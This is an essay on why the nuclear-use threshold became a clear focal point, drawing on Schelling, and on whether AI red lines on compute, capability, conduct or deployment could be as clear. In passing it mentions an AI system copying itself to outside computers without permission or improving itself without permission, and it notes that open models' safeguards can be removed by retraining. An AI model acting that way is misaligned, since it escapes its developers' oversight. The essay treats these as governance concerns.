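# Why nuclear use became a clear line, and whether lines in AI can be as clear

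## Focal points, the nuclear threshold and lines in AI

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though nuclear-armed states have fought many wars and lost a few of them. Historians and strategists have attributed this to fear of retaliation, moral revulsion and luck. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) added that the line between nuclear weapons and all others is so clear that two enemies can both see it, and each can expect the other to keep to it.

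Governments and companies now have to decide where to draw lines in artificial intelligence, meaning limits on conduct that several parties might recognise. AI advances gradually, private firms build most of it for sale, and much of the work is out of sight. Whether a line in AI could ever be as clear as the one against nuclear use depends on what made the nuclear line clear.

### Meeting without a message

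Schelling starts with a man who has lost his wife in a department store. The couple never agreed where to meet if they got separated. Asking where she would go if left to herself does not help him, because he knows she is heading for wherever she thinks he will look. Each has to think of a place so obvious that the other is bound to find it obvious too.

Schelling tried written puzzles of this type on a sample he admitted was unscientific, with about forty people answering many of the questions. In one puzzle, two people must meet in New York City on a given day, with no agreed place or hour and no way to reach each other. A majority of respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling noted that the choice of place might partly reflect where he had found his respondents, in New Haven, Connecticut. A sample from elsewhere could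 well have converged on another spot, which would have worked just as well as long as both people chose it.

A focal point is an outcome that people who cannot agree openly still converge on, because each expects the others to find it obvious. It has to be both prominent and unique. On one of Schelling's maps, with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who tried to meet at the house all succeeded, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. On another map, with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

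Focal points still work when the players want different things. In another puzzle, two commanders each want as much ground as they can get, but neither wants a fight. Each must send troops to a line without knowing the other's orders, and they avoid a clash only if they choose the same line. Twenty-eight respondents drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, and of the 56 possible pairings across the two sides, 55 would end in a clash. A commander on the poorer bank may dislike the river as a boundary, but he has no obvious alternative and can't communicate with the other commander to propose one.

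The answers that several dozen people in Connecticut gave to these puzzles are limited evidence of how military commanders would act. Schelling himself thought there was stronger evidence that enemies can limit a war in the fact that the Korean War stayed limited and that the belligerents of the Second World War did not use poison gas. The claim about gas is too sweeping, since Japan used it in China, but it holds for the fighting in Europe. The puzzles gave Schelling a better idea of where to look for the limits that enemies might find.

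### Why enemies need a limit that both recognise

Adversaries in a war find it harder to coordinate than the couple in the shop. They may be unable to communicate, and if they can, neither may trust the other's promises. An offer to discuss limits can look like eagerness to stop. One side may also refuse to discuss them so that the other keeps fearing a war without limits. Yet both usually want to avoid the worst possible war, and for that they need a stopping place. If they find one without signing anything, and each keeps to it because it expects the other to do the same, they have struck a tacit bargain.

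Schelling argued that a limit of this sort has to differ from its alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives neither side a reason to stop at one point rather than the next. For example, enemies who cannot talk can follow a rule of "no gas", but they have no way to settle how much gas a rule of "some gas" would allow, or where, against whom and after what warning. He read the Korean War in the same way. The United States fought there from 1950 to 1953 without using its atomic bombs, and a rule that allowed small bombs, or bombs on certain targets, would have required the two sides to discuss terms, which they were not doing. Such a limit holds partly because of the worry that, once it breaks, the two sides will not find a replacement before the war has widened.

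Schelling also proposed a version of the game about nuclear weapons. Several people separately write down a limit on nuclear use. They may define it by the size of the weapon, the target, who fires first or anything else, and they may also write "no limit" or "no use at all". They win a prize if all the answers match. Schelling predicted that simple, all-or-nothing limits would produce matches and that finer limits would rarely match anyone else's. He reported no results, so this version remains a thought experiment.

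### Use, testing and possession

The nuclear threshold is the line between using no nuclear weapon in war and using any, whatever its size. Strategists also call it a firebreak, after the strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire. *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (Watts, 2013) opens with a remark by the strategist Herman Kahn that the firebreaks between nuclear and conventional war are "very large and very clear". Kahn thought there were other firebreaks beyond this first one, within a nuclear war, such as a mutual decision to spare cities.

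A weapon's size has no bearing on which side of the nuclear threshold it falls. The Nagasaki bomb released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. The first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, released more than 500 times as much. Using either in war would count as nuclear use, and so would using the smallest battlefield nuclear warhead.

A clear threshold can still be crossed. Watts thought the nuclear threshold was weakening, because Russian doctrine provided for using a few very small weapons to halt a conventional war, and because he saw similar signs in Pakistan, India and perhaps China. He thought the chance of nuclear use within ten or twenty years was growing. Thirteen years later nobody has crossed the line, but this does not refute him, because the twenty years have not yet passed.

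People often use "the nuclear line" loosely, to mean using a nuclear weapon in war, testing one or possessing one. States have refrained from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but they have been far less restrained about testing and possessing them.

Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). North Korea carried out six of the recent ones, the last in September 2017 (Anews, *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme*, 2026). A 1996 treaty bans all such explosions, and 188 states have signed it (Africanews, *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires*, 2026). It is still not in force because 44 particular countries must ratify it, and nine of those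 ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The norm against nuclear testing is real but unfinished, and states sometimes dispute whether others have kept to it. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so, which both deny. Africanews reported that in November 2026 the test-ban treaty's organisation sent some 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to practise checking whether a suspected test had taken place. It is hard to imagine a similar dispute over whether a state had dropped a nuclear bomb on a city.

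States can hold more or fewer nuclear weapons, and the number in military stockpiles is rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The overall total is falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads. All nine states strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

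Outsiders also have to estimate these figures, and their estimates can differ widely. According to Anews, South Korea's defence minister put the North Korean arsenal at up to 120 warheads in August 2026, while the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, put it at around 60. No estimate is needed for the number of nuclear weapons that states have exploded in war since Nagasaki, which is zero.

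The clear line, then, is the one around use. Four features of a nuclear detonation in war may account for its clarity:

- It is discrete, because a nuclear explosion draws its energy from a different source than a chemical one does, even where the two have the same yield.
- It is visible, in that outsiders learn of it soon and do not depend on the responsible state to admit it.
- Its effects are unmistakable, since no other weapon produces the same combination of blast, heat and radioactivity.
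- Few actors can cause one, and all of them are states.

Discreteness, visibility and effects are properties of a nuclear explosion. The small number of nuclear-armed states is a fact about politics and industry, and it has grown from one in August 1945 to nine today. Its contribution to the clarity of the line is the hardest to judge. A few governments can watch one another more easily than many can, but the line between nuclear and other weapons would look the same if thirty states had nuclear weapons.

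### Four kinds of line in AI

Any discussion of lines in AI needs two industry terms. A training run produces a model by using large numbers of chips, often for weeks or months, to process data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A model can drop out of this category when a competitor releases a better one, so a rule for "frontier models" covers different models from one year to the next.

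The easiest line to write down is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. A law might require developers to notify a government before any run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act already use compute thresholds. A developer plans and pays for its training runs, and it can calculate in advance whether one will cross the threshold.

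A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do. The usual example is a model that can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A developer can cross this line without knowing it, because nobody is sure what a new model can do until people have tested it. The testers must then decide how much help counts as real.

A line can also concern what an AI system does once it is running, such as copying itself without permission to computers outside its developer's control. The model might have been able to do this for months before doing it, so the conduct line is separate from the capability line even when both concern the same skill. The system may also cross the conduct line against the wishes of every person involved, which cannot happen when someone deliberately decides to use a nuclear weapon.

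The remaining kind of line concerns deployment, meaning the jobs people give a system. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses their agreement alongside a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed. The rule on human control is short and all-or-nothing, much like "no gas", but it is harder to tell whether a state follows it. According to Kristensen and Korda, AI now contributes to many nuclear command and control systems. The common assumption is that it does support work there, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, and has no part in the decision to launch, but these systems are so secret that outsiders cannot confirm this.

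None of these lines neatly matches the nuclear threshold, which applies to use. A training run is closer to building a weapon than to firing one, so a limit on training compute is more like a limit on possession, and limits on possessing nuclear weapons have a poor record. Lines around conduct and deployment are closer to limits on use. A claim that AI needs "a line like the nuclear one" can refer to either kind of limit, and the two would need quite different evidence.

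There are three views on whether any of these lines could be as clear as the nuclear threshold. The first is that the nuclear line comes from physics and that AI has nothing like it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, for instance, lists "threshold observability" among the first differences between the two technologies. The second is that the nuclear line comes from shared expectations, so people can draw lines in AI too if they can get one another to expect them. The third is that computing hardware could provide the physical line that software lacks, because the largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders might be able to measure their use.

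## The view that physics drew the nuclear line and AI has nothing like it

People who credit physics with the nuclear line can point to the energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions. A uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts (a tiny unit of energy used for single atoms) when it splits, while the most energetic chemical reactions release about 5 electron volts per atom. Both numbers appear in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the blogger fiefoe's (2021) reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. Every explosive before 1945 got its energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, and no improvement in chemistry could have made up a factor of 40 million.

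Schelling's two commanders stopped at the river because it was already on the map. On this view, physics provided the nuclear line in much the same way, but AI has no comparable line already in place.

### Seven thousand years of progress in one bomb

The gap per kilogram is smaller than the gap per atom because uranium atoms are heavy, but Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, still put it at several million to one in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), one of the first books on what the bomb meant for war. The early bombs fell well short of that ratio, since most of their weight was not nuclear fuel and much of the fuel never split. Katja Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as effective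 by 1960.

In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the research group AI Impacts compared this break with the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, relative to TNT. Assuming exponential growth since gunpowder, it estimated that the old rate of progress would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the Nagasaki bomb. Assuming linear growth instead, or leaving out gunpowder, still gave more than 3,000 years. These are extrapolations from a handful of explosives, so the exact number of years means little, but chemical explosives had improved so slowly that no plausible trend leads from them to the bomb.

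The jump disappears if explosive power is measured per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that another bomb of the Nagasaki type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including each early bomb's share of the cost of the factories raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no evidence that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper for their explosive power. Whether a technology brings a jump depends partly on what is measured, and this will also be true of AI.

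### One plane over Hiroshima

For a bomber, weight matters more than price. Brodie estimated that the Hiroshima bomb completely destroyed about four square miles and did substantial damage across about twenty-seven. One aircraft delivered it, and he thought ordinary bombs would have taken at least 500 sorties to do the same damage. Some air force officers told the press that two days of routine bombing would have done as much. Brodie agreed, but replied that the same 500 bombers, loaded with atomic bombs, could in principle destroy 500 Hiroshimas in those two days.

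He also pointed out that the energy figures overstate the bomb's destructiveness, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy. By that rule, a single bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT reaches about 27 times as far as a one-ton bomb and flattens about 740 times the area. 20,000 one-ton bombs, spread out so that their blasts didn't overlap, would release the same energy and flatten 20,000 times the area.

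Brodie thought the bomb was new because of how fast it destroyed as well as how much energy it released. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted in *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he granted that TNT and incendiaries can destroy a city just as effectively, but wrote that the essential change was that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". He still thought it differed in kind from earlier improvements in weapons, calling it "a change of quite another character". Frederick Dunn, who wrote the book's introduction, described physicists struggling to convince the public that the new force was "a different kind of difference".

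Brodie had a reason for thinking so that bears directly on the nuclear threshold. One bomb of the Nagasaki type would already wipe out a small or medium-sized city, so a bomb fifty times as powerful would add little there. The differences among atomic bombs mattered much less to him than the gap between any atomic bomb and everything before it. A line in that gap can ignore the size of the weapon, as the nuclear threshold does. (Engineers later narrowed the gap from the nuclear side by building very small warheads.)

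A critic writing for the Hoover Institution objects that Brodie and his co-authors derived permanent rules from two bombs dropped on two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions. The objection is fair for hardened targets. It also weakens the view that physics drew the line, because if Brodie exaggerated and governments believed him anyway, their beliefs helped draw it.

People can recognise a line drawn by physics only once they know about it, and they learned about the nuclear line from Hiroshima. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes the bomb's impact as "both instantaneous and visible to all". Japan surrendered within days, and new alliances formed over the following years.

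"Visible to all" is too strong for the first few days. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Atomic bomb x factor military policy*, Nagasaki was scarcely better prepared than Hiroshima had been three days earlier, and the newspapers had mentioned Hiroshima only vaguely. Americans knew more because President Harry Truman had announced the attack. Brodie, until then a naval theorist, saw the headlines on 7 August and within days had switched from sea power to nuclear strategy. He later suggested that Washington used such a large air operation for each bomb partly to ensure that the first demonstration succeeded. Nobody could have hidden the destruction of a city for long, but it became world news overnight because the U.S. government wanted it to.

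### What AI is missing

The argument that AI has nothing like the nuclear line draws on several writers, none of whom discusses focal points. Most of them make the common complaint that nuclear arms control is a bad template for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and lists critics who object that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect and partly controlled by private developers.

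The Modern War Institute's point about observability concerns the arrival of superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Each great power may miss the signs of it in the other's laboratories, though strategists often assume it would see them. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Washington in 1957, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did so again with a cheap and capable model. Western aircraft could at least pick up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. A laboratory that had just built a superintelligence would release no such traces, and the world might take some time to agree that it had built one.

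Washington learned from the 1949 test that Stalin had the bomb, and discovering a superintelligence in a laboratory would likewise be evidence of possession, not use. The Modern War Institute gives good reason to think that outsiders would find it harder to detect an advanced AI than a nuclear arsenal. Whether they would notice someone using such an AI against them is a separate question.

Even a powerful AI might change the world slowly. On this point, the Modern War Institute draws on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to absorb such technologies often matters more than its ability to invent them. Nobody can name the day electricity changed the balance of power. If AI spreads the same way, its effects may become obvious to everyone without any single event that people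 can identify as crossing a line.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) looks instead at what a technology is worth to the state that has it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country's first nuclear weapons have a binary value: "you either have them or you don't." Even the oldest and crudest bomb, they say, changes how other governments treat its owner. As evidence, they cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow. Old aircraft carriers and machine guns don't have this effect, and Horowitz and Kahn group AI with these because its value varies with how well it performs.

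This is a good argument about possession, but a binary value does not create restraint. The jump in value that comes with a first bomb makes the line clear, but it also gives governments a strong reason to cross it. Using a bomb against a nuclear-armed enemy offers no comparable gain and invites retaliation. The Iranian case is also less binary than it looks. Israel and the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow without waiting for Iran to have a weapon. They were reacting to its progress towards a bomb, which is a matter of degree.

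Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the main difference is that AI development is diffuse, with tens of firms and countries involved and most of the work private. A government that helps another build a nuclear programme has to ship reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders, which intelligence agencies can spot fairly easily. But once a developer releases an AI model openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training.

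Klyman and Piliero also see a hard line between civil and military nuclear work, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel. They overstate the split, since France separates plutonium to make fuel for its power stations. But AI lacks even a rough line of this kind. The same system that helps a chemist find a new drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and no setting or mode inside the model separates the harmful use from the helpful one.

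These two authors argue that governments can restrain what they do with a technology even when they cannot stop it spreading. They cite the agreement between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, and the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. They would like a similar pledge on the use of AI in influence operations. American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge. There would have been much less room for dispute if the pledge had set a line as clear as the nuclear threshold.

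Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think people have been comparing AI with the wrong nuclear catastrophe. In *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), they compare it to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. Such harm travels through large systems in ways nobody can fully predict. They see the same pattern in AI that spreads disinformation, deepens political divisions and fills the media with synthetic material.

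If they are right, AI resembles the part of the nuclear danger where a line is hardest to draw. Nobody knows exactly how many burning cities would bring on a nuclear winter. In *Nuclear winter* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked experts whether any nuclear war would stay below that threshold, since a limited exchange might escalate. Two enemies could hardly reach an unspoken agreement to stop just short of a point that their own scientists cannot locate.

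Yet the nuclear threshold is already a clear line that guards against nuclear winter. It applies to the use of the weapon, which comes well before the harm. A clear line is therefore possible even when the harm is slow and uncertain, as long as some distinct act has to come first. It is hard to say what that act would be for disinformation and political division.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. Schelling thought all-or-nothing limits were the ones enemies could find. Both can be right, because a crude picture of a threat may mislead a government even though a crude rule helps it know where to stop.

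### From missing features to missing lines

These writers supply most of an argument about lines in AI, but its causal steps have to come from elsewhere. Written out in full, it makes four claims:

- A nuclear detonation in war is discrete, sudden, public and unmistakable, and few governments can cause one.
- Those features made the nuclear threshold a focal point.
- AI has no comparable features.
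- Without such features, no line can be as focal as the nuclear one.

If all four are true, no line in AI can be as clear as the one against nuclear use.

People who attribute the nuclear line to shared expectations dispute the claim that physical features made it focal. Watts partly supports the physics view, since he attributes non-use to the "sheer destructiveness" of nuclear weapons. But he writes of a perception that they are different, and not every official shared it. In February 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the United States should consider using tactical atomic weapons in Korea, though in the end he did not use them. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction between atomic weapons and all others a "false distinction" and wanted to break it down. The physics had not changed since 1945, and it did not settle the matter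 for Dulles. A defender of the physics view can answer that Dulles would not have needed to break down a distinction that nobody saw.

The claim that only physical features can make a line stand out is even weaker, and the same people can dispute it too. In Schelling's map puzzles, a house or a crossroads could serve equally well as a meeting point, as long as the map had only one. Physics may have made the nuclear line stand out, but other features may be able to do the same for other lines.

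Advocates of hardware limits agree that physical features matter but argue that AI has them too. Klyman and Piliero concede that a large model, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs, in this case advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have already moved such chips past export controls and that better algorithms can reduce the need for them, so chips are not equivalent to plutonium. Whether AI differs enough from nuclear weapons to support the view also depends on two other disputed questions, which are how reliably outsiders can detect a crossing in either field and how many actors have to respect the line.

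Hatz defends the nuclear analogy but does not dispute any of the four claims. She argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Someone could agree with her and still expect every line in AI to be blurrier than the nuclear one.

### If superintelligence came suddenly

People who hold this view allow for one exception. Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else. But they call the idea ambiguous and unproven, and add that AI, unlike a half-built bomb, is already valuable well short of that point. The Modern War Institute grants that the comparison with the nuclear revolution "appears compelling" in the hypothetical case of a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and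 disables an enemy's command systems.

Grace's article helps to distinguish two nuclear leaps. The leap in explosive power happened once, in the history of weapons. The other happens inside a single pile of nuclear fuel, which passes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The reaction grows if each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one other, and dies out if it sets off fewer. According to Grace, people such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have the pile in mind when they use nuclear weapons as an analogy for rapid progress in AI. An AI that improves its own design might pass a similar point, after which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

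A jump like that would make AI discrete, contrary to the rest of the argument, but not visible. The Modern War Institute doubts that either side would know when such a loop had properly started. A lasting advantage might also leave the winner with no rival strong enough for a tacit bargain. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and most of the restraint since then has been between adversaries who could hurt each other.

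Governments would also need to know where the jump was before they reached it. When the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they took measurements as the pile grew, which let them predict which layer of graphite and uranium would start a self-sustaining reaction. AI developers have no such calculation for a model that improves itself.

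## The view that expectations drew the line, so AI lines can be drawn too

Dulles wanted to break down the distinction between nuclear and other weapons because he thought it was false. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that engineers had made nuclear weapons so small and varied that their technical characteristics gave little basis, "if any", for treating them as special in a limited war. But he thought the distinction existed anyway, because each side expected the other to act on it.

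If expectations can create a clear line, the lack of a physical gap in AI matters less than it seems to. Governments and companies could choose a line, lead one another to expect that it will be respected, and so make it as firm as the nuclear threshold. Schelling's argument supports part of this hope, but he set a condition that is hard to meet in AI.

### When a chemical explosion is bigger than a nuclear one

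The smallest nuclear warhead the United States ever put into service was the W54, which it developed in the late 1950s. Depending on the version, it had a yield of 10 to 1,000 tons of TNT. The army mounted it on the Davy Crockett, a gun with a crew of five and a range of at most 2.5 miles. Several chemical explosions have matched or beaten the weakest W54:

| Explosion | Type | Yield in tons of TNT |
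|---|---|---|
| W54 warhead, weakest version | Nuclear | 10 |
| MOAB, the most powerful conventional bomb the US has dropped | Chemical | 11 |
| Test of a Davy Crockett in Nevada, July 1962 | Nuclear | 18 |
| Accident in the port of Beirut, 2020 | Chemical | about 1,100 |
| Minor Scale, a US military test in New Mexico, 1985 | Chemical | about 4,000 |
| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | Nuclear | about 20,000 |

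A warehouse fire in Beirut set off 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which released roughly 60 times as much energy as the Davy Crockett test. In Minor Scale, the US military used a huge pile of chemical explosive as a substitute for a nuclear bomb to test how its equipment would withstand the blast. Nobody counts Minor Scale as a nuclear explosion, but every government would have called it nuclear use if an American crew had fired one Davy Crockett at Soviet tanks.

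People who credit physics with the line can fairly reply that the W54 weighed about 25 kilograms and the MOAB weighs nearly ten tonnes, so the nuclear weapon still releases far more energy per kilogram. A small nuclear warhead also kills with radiation, which no chemical explosive does. Nuclear and conventional weapons therefore differ physically, but not always in the size of the explosion. To draw the line, governments had to treat the source of the energy as what mattered, and Dulles was among those who thought they could have treated it as a detail.

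### Why an enemy would respond to a very small bomb

People who wanted to use small nuclear weapons argued that an accurate, low-yield warhead is just another kind of artillery. Schelling was willing to accept the comparison, but he objected that they had analysed only what the weapons do, when the question was how two enemies find a limit and why they keep to it.

Schelling compared weapons with nationalities and borders. A Chinese soldier is much like a North Korean one, and the ground is much the same a hundred miles north and south of the Soviet-Iranian border. Yet a war changes when a new nationality joins it or an army crosses a border. He called these distinctions "legalistic" rather than legal, since no law forced Moscow to treat a shallow incursion as a new kind of war.

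Moscow would probably have treated it as one anyway. Suppose Western troops cross the Soviet border by a few miles. If the Soviet Union does nothing, it has accepted that its territory is open to a gradually expanding war, and there may be no obvious place further in where the invaders would stop. It therefore has a strong reason to respond drastically. The West can foresee this, so it has a reason to stay on its own side. This reasoning hardly depends on how much damage the troops could do in those few miles.

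Schelling thought the same reasoning kept small nuclear weapons out of limited wars. An enemy hit by one tiny warhead has to consider what it would be tacitly agreeing to if it let the attack pass. He concluded that a limit usually has to correspond to some difference in the world, but that "the authority is in the expectations themselves". He noted that bows and arrows also kill and maim, but people don't ban them because there is a tradition of using them, while nuclear weapons had acquired a tradition of non-use.

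Small warheads even strengthened the case for a limit of zero. Once engineers could build nuclear weapons of almost any size, for almost any target, nobody could find a natural break between acceptable and unacceptable uses. A one-kiloton limit would be no easier to justify than a two-kiloton limit. As engineers filled the gap between chemical and nuclear explosions, they left fewer places to stop once a war had gone nuclear.

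Schelling imagined a prize for people who chose matching limits. He used it to show that words such as "simple" and "obvious" have a testable meaning here, because one can count how many answers match. He did not claim that the winning limit would survive a real war.

### Defending the line where it seemed not to matter

Forty-five years later, in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) attributed much of the uniqueness of nuclear weapons to people's perception of them as unique. As evidence, he described several cases in which people defended the line even against weapons or projects that seemed fairly harmless by nuclear standards.

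One was the neutron bomb, a small warhead that kills with a burst of neutrons at distances where its blast and heat are moderate. Its opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they could not use other nuclear weapons, because it was small and left buildings standing. Its use might then lead, step by step, to the use of larger weapons. Schelling thought this argument was valid, whether or not it should have settled the matter. He said the bomb stayed on the drawing board under President Jimmy Carter. Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981, but the United States never deployed the weapon in Europe, where it was meant to stop Soviet tanks.

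Another case was the peaceful nuclear explosion. Engineers proposed to blast new river beds in northern Russia, a canal to divert the Nile and harbours in developing countries. Schelling thought these plans failed because people worried they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In 1960 he had already listed "nuclear dynamite" among the things a government might try if it wanted to wear away the distinction. A plan in the 1970s proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling watched arms controllers and energy analysts reject it unanimously, without bothering to argue.

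The worry may have been exaggerated. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, and the line against using nuclear weapons in war survived. Perhaps people could easily tell an explosion in a gas field from an attack on an army. If so, the line was sturdier than its defenders believed, and it could hold without a taboo on every nuclear explosion.

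Schelling also pointed to lines that don't depend on nuclear physics, such as the one against poison gas. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling observed that one could say the same of gas. Yet as far as anyone knows, Eisenhower never proposed using gas when he commanded the Allied armies in Europe.

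Nationality worked in a similar way. The United States could send Israel $5 billion in fuel, ammunition and spare parts during a war, and other governments would see this as less of an intervention than sending a single company of American infantry. In Korea, American aircraft never bombed air bases in China. According to Schelling, Chinese planes flying from Manchuria to attack American targets touched down briefly at North Korean airstrips so that the raids would count as coming from North Korea. The Yalu River, which marks the border, was a similar line. General Douglas MacArthur could not have argued that going only a little way into China would hardly matter.

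These examples show that a line can be sharp without an energy gap. They don't show how often such lines hold, because Schelling mostly chose ones that did. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities, but that restraint collapsed within about a year. Fear of retaliation also helps explain why the armies in Europe didn't use gas, just as it helps explain why nuclear weapons haven't been used since 1945. That fear is still a kind of expectation, but a more ordinary one than respect for a tradition.

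### From "other munitions" to a political decision

The physics of nuclear weapons cannot easily explain how American policy on them changed. In October 1953 Dulles said that "somehow or other" the government must remove the taboo on nuclear weapons. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which the United States would consider them "as available for use as other munitions". The following year American officials told a restricted NATO meeting that nuclear weapons must now count as conventional. But in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that using one would be a political decision of the highest order.

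Nuclear weapons had become smaller and easier to use on a battlefield in those eleven years. If the line depended on physical differences alone, it should have become less clear. But the record of non-use had grown. Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years", which Schelling read as describing an investment that had become more valuable with each crisis that passed without a nuclear explosion.

Schelling doubted that Eisenhower's officials could ever have ended the taboo by announcing that it was over. He argued that tacit conventions can be harder to destroy than written ones because they exist in people's minds, not in a document that can be torn up. In the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. That ability would have been useless in a war that was sure to go nuclear. Schelling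 took the spending as better evidence of what Soviet leaders expected than anything they said.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw lines in AI, because it means that people can strengthen a line by what they do. But they probably can't do it quickly. A government could not end the nuclear tradition by declaring it over, so campaigners probably can't start one in AI just by announcing it. Luck also played a large part in the nuclear tradition's survival. Schelling asked whether it would have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Richard Nixon had used it in Vietnam, and answered that we do not know.

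### What an expectation can attach to

Schelling's 1960 appendix also points to the main difficulty in drawing lines for AI. He wrote that the limits enemies can find have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". The line needs a difference in kind, like the one between "no gas" and "some gas". Such a difference also makes violations easier to recognise and helps a government control its own commanders.

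The difference need not be important in itself. Schelling thought that a parallel of latitude, the international date line or even the North Pole might do, if the area offered nothing better. For example, American officers picked the 38th parallel off a map in August 1945 to divide the Soviet and American occupation zones in Korea, and it followed no river or mountain range. The line didn't stop North Korean troops from invading in June 1950, but when they crossed it, nobody doubted what they had done.

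Schelling thought that expectations, rather than physics, give a limit its authority, but that people can attach those expectations only to a category with a clear edge. Nuclear weapons offered such a category, even after they had become small. Chemistry provides the edge for gas, and law and politics provide it for nationality and borders. The two sides of the argument about AI are therefore closer than they seem, since they can agree that a line needs an edge and still disagree about whether AI has any.

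### A call for red lines without a line in it

The best-known attempt to create shared lines in AI is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers, and the number has since passed 300. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

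The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The text that people signed contains no red lines, but a separate Q&A gives examples, including bans on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, on systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, and on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission. The organisers endorse none of these in particular and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

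A user called habryka on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that hardly any of the examples marked a clear boundary. A red line, in habryka's view, is a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. But some of the examples describe things that AI systems already do, and others describe skills that improve a little with each new model. Habryka also invented three more prohibitions, on AI that threatens many people's jobs, spreads inaccurate information or takes water from communities that are short of it. Habryka thought all three were terrible, but saw nothing in the campaign's definition that would exclude them.

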